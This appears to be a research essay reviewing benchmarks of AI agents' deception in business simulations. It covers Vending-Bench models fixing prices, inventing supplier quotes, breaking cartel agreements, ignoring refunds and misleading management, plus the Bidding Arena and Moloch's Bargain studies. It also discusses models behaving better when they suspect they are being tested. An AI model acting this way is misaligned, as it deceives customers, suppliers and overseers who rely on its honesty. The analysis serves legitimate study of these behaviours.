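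| Model | Arena round | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 |

All five models earned less when they had competitors. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol alone but slightly worse against it.

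### An honest model that lost and a cartel that did not pay

Several Claude models from early 2026 formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, tested in May, fixed prices less often and that the researchers found no other deception. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than its predecessors when playing alone and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the arena.

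Most of the mistakes that Andon Labs lists for Opus 4.8 have nothing to do with honesty, so honesty may not be what cost it money. The model sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the arena, where customers almost always choose the cheapest option, it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped.

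Honesty may have contributed to the high prices Opus 4.8 paid suppliers. Opus 4.7, one of the models that invented competing offers, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.8, and it cited real prices to suppliers.

Opus 4.8 fixed prices knowingly. In one run it considered whether a competitor might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. On another occasion it declined to collude because doing so was "probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had justified similar refusals by saying that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8's reason resembles that of a supplier that bids honestly only because the buyer penalises lies, so it would probably collude if it expected no punishment.

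Claude Fable 5 played five arena games in June against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock to control the competitor's prices. It finished behind both other models.

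Five games are too few to say much about how often Fable 5 colludes. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a cartel. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because Fable 5 still sent emails about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails.

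In one run, Fable 5 rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor and wrote that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

### The $2.15 agreement

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in the arena. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Sol promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

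Suppose that 100 customers a day buy the cheapest drink and that sellers with equal prices share them equally. If all three charge $2.15, each makes a profit of about $21.67 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 while the others keep to the agreement makes $64. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight and that Opus 5 matched the lower price the next day. With all three at $2.14, each would make $21.33 a day, only 34 cents less than under the agreement. At that rate, Sol's losses would take about four months to cancel its first-day gain.

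Matching the new price was therefore a very weak punishment. If the others had started a price war that cut the price to $1.60, each seller would have made only $3.33 a day, and three days of this would have cost Sol more than it had gained. But the price war would have hurt the other two sellers just as much, so a threat to start one might not be believable.

Sol broke the agreement first, but after Opus 5 matched its price, Sol complained to the management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus 5. The complaint looks like an attempt to mislead the management about who was to blame. It achieved nothing because the management never acted on complaints.

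Whether Sol's original proposal was a lie depends on what Sol intended at the time. The speed of the price cut suggests that Sol had planned it, but Sol could also have made the proposal sincerely and then noticed that undercutting was profitable. The evidence of intent is clearer for Opus 5. According to Inc. Russia, it planned to undercut its partners on the most profitable products while still negotiating minimum prices with them.

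Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. It broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. These totals don't show which model was most likely to break an agreement, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. They are also a poor measure of harm, since a seller that secretly undercuts a cartel deceives its competitors but its customers pay less.

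Refunds are a better measure of how the models treated customers. Over six arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655, TechRepublic reports. Opus 5 never lied to customers directly, but it deliberately ignored requests from people who were owed money. In one game it reasoned that ignoring them would save money and effort and carry no clear penalty. It gained little from this. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its average final balance, and Sol still finished first.

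### Lies without cartels

In the September round, three new models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, each played six games alone and then played each other in four arena games. None of them joined a cartel, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up on purpose. This rule is close to the philosophical definition of deception, but it probably misses some lies, since a model can mislead without mentioning a figure.

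In one game, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received from its current supplier. The new supplier matched the false price, so the lie cut the cost of a soda by about a quarter. In another game, Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 21% and presented the results as what that distributor had charged. It also said it had bought from the distributor for months, when it had done so for only about three weeks.

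Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler to lower its price from $2.55 to $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the wholesaler was already charging $2.45. It sometimes received the same shipment twice, and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide this from the supplier. GPT-6 Sol kept goods its suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and sold stock it had promised to remove from sale. It was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, although GPT-5.6 Sol had already broken promises to competitors in July.

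The models invented these prices in games they played alone, so deception did not require competition from other machines. The suppliers' interests still conflicted with the model's in every game. An invented quote is cheap talk. Human buyers make such claims so often that an experienced supplier might ignore them, but at least one simulated supplier believed Opus 5.5 and lowered its price.

Across these rounds, the more deceptive models did not consistently earn more. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and won three of the four arena games in September. But GPT-6 Astra, which according to Andon Labs never lied, had the highest average of any model playing alone, at $15,515. Opus 5.5 lied and earned less than Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol when playing alone. The models differ in many other skills, so their balances don't show how much any of them gained by lying. Measuring that would require comparing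 the same model with and without the option to lie.

### The Bidding Arena

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a test that closely resembles the valve contract. In the Bidding Arena, two language-model agents compete for a client's business. Each agent's only goal is to win, and each has a private profile that lists its true abilities, costs and deadlines. The client sees what the bidders say but not their profiles. Afterwards, an auditor that can see everything marks the false claims.

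The researchers wrote 50 such contests, from technology consulting to retail services, and tested six models. In the simplest version, each bidder submits one proposal without seeing the other's. The models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, and in 90% to 98% when the instructions allowed it.

The models' lies won them few contracts at first. Without permission to deceive, no model won more than 10% of its sessions. The paper's opening illustration suggests one reason. In it, a bidder lacks the abilities the client wants and wins nothing until it learns to deceive more effectively. Like the valve supplier that can't meet the deadline, such a bidder has little to gain from telling the truth.

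In the next experiment, each model studied the record of a session, including its opponent's moves, then drew a lesson from it and rewrote its own instructions. Its internal parameters stayed the same. The table compares the models before and after this revision. The models again had no explicit permission to deceive.

| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session | Share of turns with a false claim |
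|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 | 54% → 70% |

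Press reports have quoted a rise in deception of 12 to 20 percentage points for the three Chinese models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which is the rise in the share of turns containing a false claim. The share of sessions with a false claim rose by only 4 to 8 points, because it was already close to 100%. The three American models showed similar rises on both measures. The figures for turns are also hard to interpret, because the "before" column repeats the results for single proposals, and the two shares should be equal if a session has only one turn.

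Every model won far more contracts after the revision. Ying and colleagues attribute this to better lies, but their figures allow another explanation. DeepSeek had the largest rise in deceptive turns and the smallest rise in contracts won, while GPT-5 gained the most contracts with a smaller rise in deception than DeepSeek. The models had also just seen an opponent's bid and the client's decision, so they may have learned what this client liked to read, which could have won them more contracts even if they had learned nothing new about lying.

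Permission to lie did not reliably help either. In a longer contest between Kimi and Qwen, where bidders could question each other's claims, one model's win rate was 80% without permission to deceive and 66% with it. That model also made fewer false claims without permission.

To compare honest and deceptive strategies, the researchers steered some models towards honesty during the revision and others towards deception. Gemini won every contest after the honest version, and Kimi won 90% after the deceptive one. But the experiment compares two kinds of partly dishonest bidder, because the models steered towards honesty still made a false claim in about 40% of their turns. Among these models, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for models that received no steering. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical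 effort that honesty requires, but they define it as a count of lies.

Deceptive strategies seemed to transfer better to new contests than honest ones. The researchers took strategies developed in one contest and tried them in nine others. Unrevised models won 11% to 22% of these. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with strategies steered towards deception, while Qwen won 67% with a strategy steered towards honesty. This result is plausible because a deceptive bidder can claim to meet any client's requirements, while an honest one has to find real strengths that suit each new client. But nine contests is a small sample, and the gap for Qwen is about three contests.

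### Whether deception is stable in the Bidding Arena

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they did not test whether a few honest bidders could spread among deceivers. The models revised their instructions only once, so no strategy had time to become common, decline or return. The researchers chose a single revision to measure its immediate effect without long-term drift. This is a reasonable way to study how bidders respond to losing, but it does not show where repeated revision would lead.

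The client also never learned, unlike the receivers in Vieira and Fontanari's coin game. GPT-4o played the client in every session of the Bidding Arena and did not revise its instructions. A client that knew nine in ten bidders were making false claims would stop relying on claims, ask for evidence or penalise the bidders it caught. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the arena may not capture how reputations work over time.

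GPT-4o served as both the client and the auditor. The auditor had information the client lacked, so it could detect lies that had misled the client, but the two could share the same weaknesses. If GPT-4o tends to accept a certain kind of exaggeration, it may reward the exaggeration as the client and fail to mark it as the auditor, and the count would leave out some of the most successful lies. The auditor might also treat ordinary sales talk as deceptive, which would raise the figures for every model. The researchers report that GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with people's, which makes a large error less likely.

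To test whether deception is stable, the researchers would need a population of bidders and clients that keep learning over many contests. They could let deception become common, add a few honest bidders, and see whether the honest bidders' share grew. They could then repeat the test with clients that can check claims or refuse to deal with known liars.

The experiment gives better evidence that the lies were deliberate. Ying and colleagues examined the unsteered models' written reflections and found that Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When asked, these models also recognised all of their own false claims. When steered towards deception, Gemini recognised only 67% of its false claims and Qwen 70%. The researchers describe this as rationalisation that can develop into self-deception. A simpler possibility is that a model told to use misleading tactics no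 longer classes some of them as deceptive.

### Training models on what persuades

The models in the Bidding Arena changed only their written instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou instead trained small open-weight models for competitive success. The models wrote product advertisements, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between competing messages, and the models learned from its preferences.

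| Task | Gain in competitive success | Rise in misleading or harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting engagement | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Misleading content increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Lying itself was not rewarded, but some of the messages the audience preferred were misleading, and training led the models to produce more like them.

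All the figures in the table are relative increases, so they do not show how common misleading content was. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but it could have started from a low level. The audience members were language models, which may reward different messages from those that persuade people. A simulated voter also never discovers that a candidate's claim was false. Because real customers sometimes discover that a seller's claims were false, a seller trained on repeat purchases might learn to exaggerate less than one trained on first impressions.

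### Why models deceive when nobody tells them to

Telling a model to maximise its balance may give it a reason to deceive, but something else must determine whether it does. The Vending-Bench models all had the same goal and behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 cited real prices and GPT-6 Astra never lied, while Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories. Astra probably passed up some profit, because an invented quote could lower a supplier's price in its market and carried no clear penalty. A pure maximiser would have lied if it had noticed that opportunity.

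The wording of the instructions is another possible cause. A model told that Andon Labs will judge it "solely" on its balance may infer that its employer does not care how it earns the money. If the instructions also say to do whatever it takes, the model could reasonably read them as permission to bluff. Vaid's experiments on cheating show how much a single sentence can matter. TechRepublic mentions another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested.

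There is also evidence that wording alone does not explain the deception. In the Bidding Arena, explicit permission to deceive raised the share of sessions with a false claim by only 4 to 8 percentage points. El and Zou's models became more misleading despite instructions to be truthful. Rerunning the same models on Vending-Bench with one added sentence forbidding false statements to suppliers and competitors would be an easy way to test the effect of wording there. Even if the added sentence worked, the original result would be worrying, because people rarely think to tell an assistant not to lie when they give it a task.

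The models may also be imitating people. They learned from human writing, in which buyers claim to have better offers and companies overstate what they can do. A model asked to run a business might reproduce this behaviour without working out that deception serves its goal. Fable 5's phrase "market stabilization" is the sort of euphemism a human executive might use.

Some lies seem too closely fitted to the situation to be simple imitation. For instance, Opus 5.5 worked backwards from its real prices to produce a believable false list. Imitation also doesn't easily explain why successive models from the same company differ so much, unless later training changed which people they imitate. It may better explain where a model gets the idea of inventing a quote than why one model acts on the idea and another does not.

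Many of the models recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Lying to an imaginary supplier harms nobody, and a model that reasons this way might behave better in a real shop. But awareness of the simulation can also improve a model's behaviour. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it for doing so. A model that suspects someone is testing its honesty has a similar reason to be careful.

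According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models recognized the setting as artificial and that the results were individual observations more than a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, did not think this was a reason to dismiss the results. He argued that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do.

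A test with real money could help settle this. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The 15 businesses shown on its results page had made only 12 sales in total, and every business was losing money. Because the customers and suppliers are real, the models cannot excuse a lie by saying that no real person would be harmed. But with so few sales, they have had few occasions to lie or to keep their word.

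Training is the most likely reason for the differences between models, because the instructions and the simulated market were largely the same for all of them. The comparison is cleanest for models that played alone, because in the arena a model's conduct also depends on its competitors. A model that never proposes a cartel may still join one, as Opus 4.8 did when Fable 5 invited it. Differences in ability also matter, because under Andon Labs' definition a model lies about a supplier's price only if it remembers the real one.

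Changes across the Claude family suggest that training can affect one kind of misconduct without affecting another. Opus 5 joined cartels in every arena game and also invented competing offers. Opus 5.5 refused to collude but still invented offers and withheld refunds. This looks more like a rule against cartels than a general commitment to honesty, although we can't tell from Andon Labs' results what changed in training. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when researchers tried to induce it, but it lied to a supplier and fixed prices. Andon Labs cautiously suggests that the model's limits depend more on how easily an action can be detected than on how much harm it does. Training would produce that pattern if it penalised only the misconduct that developers noticed.

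Developers may also miss deception because they look for it in situations other than those where it occurs. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. In the same month, the model invented supplier quotes and broke agreements in the arena. Both findings can be true if a model has learned to be honest with the people it works for but not with the people it bargains against.
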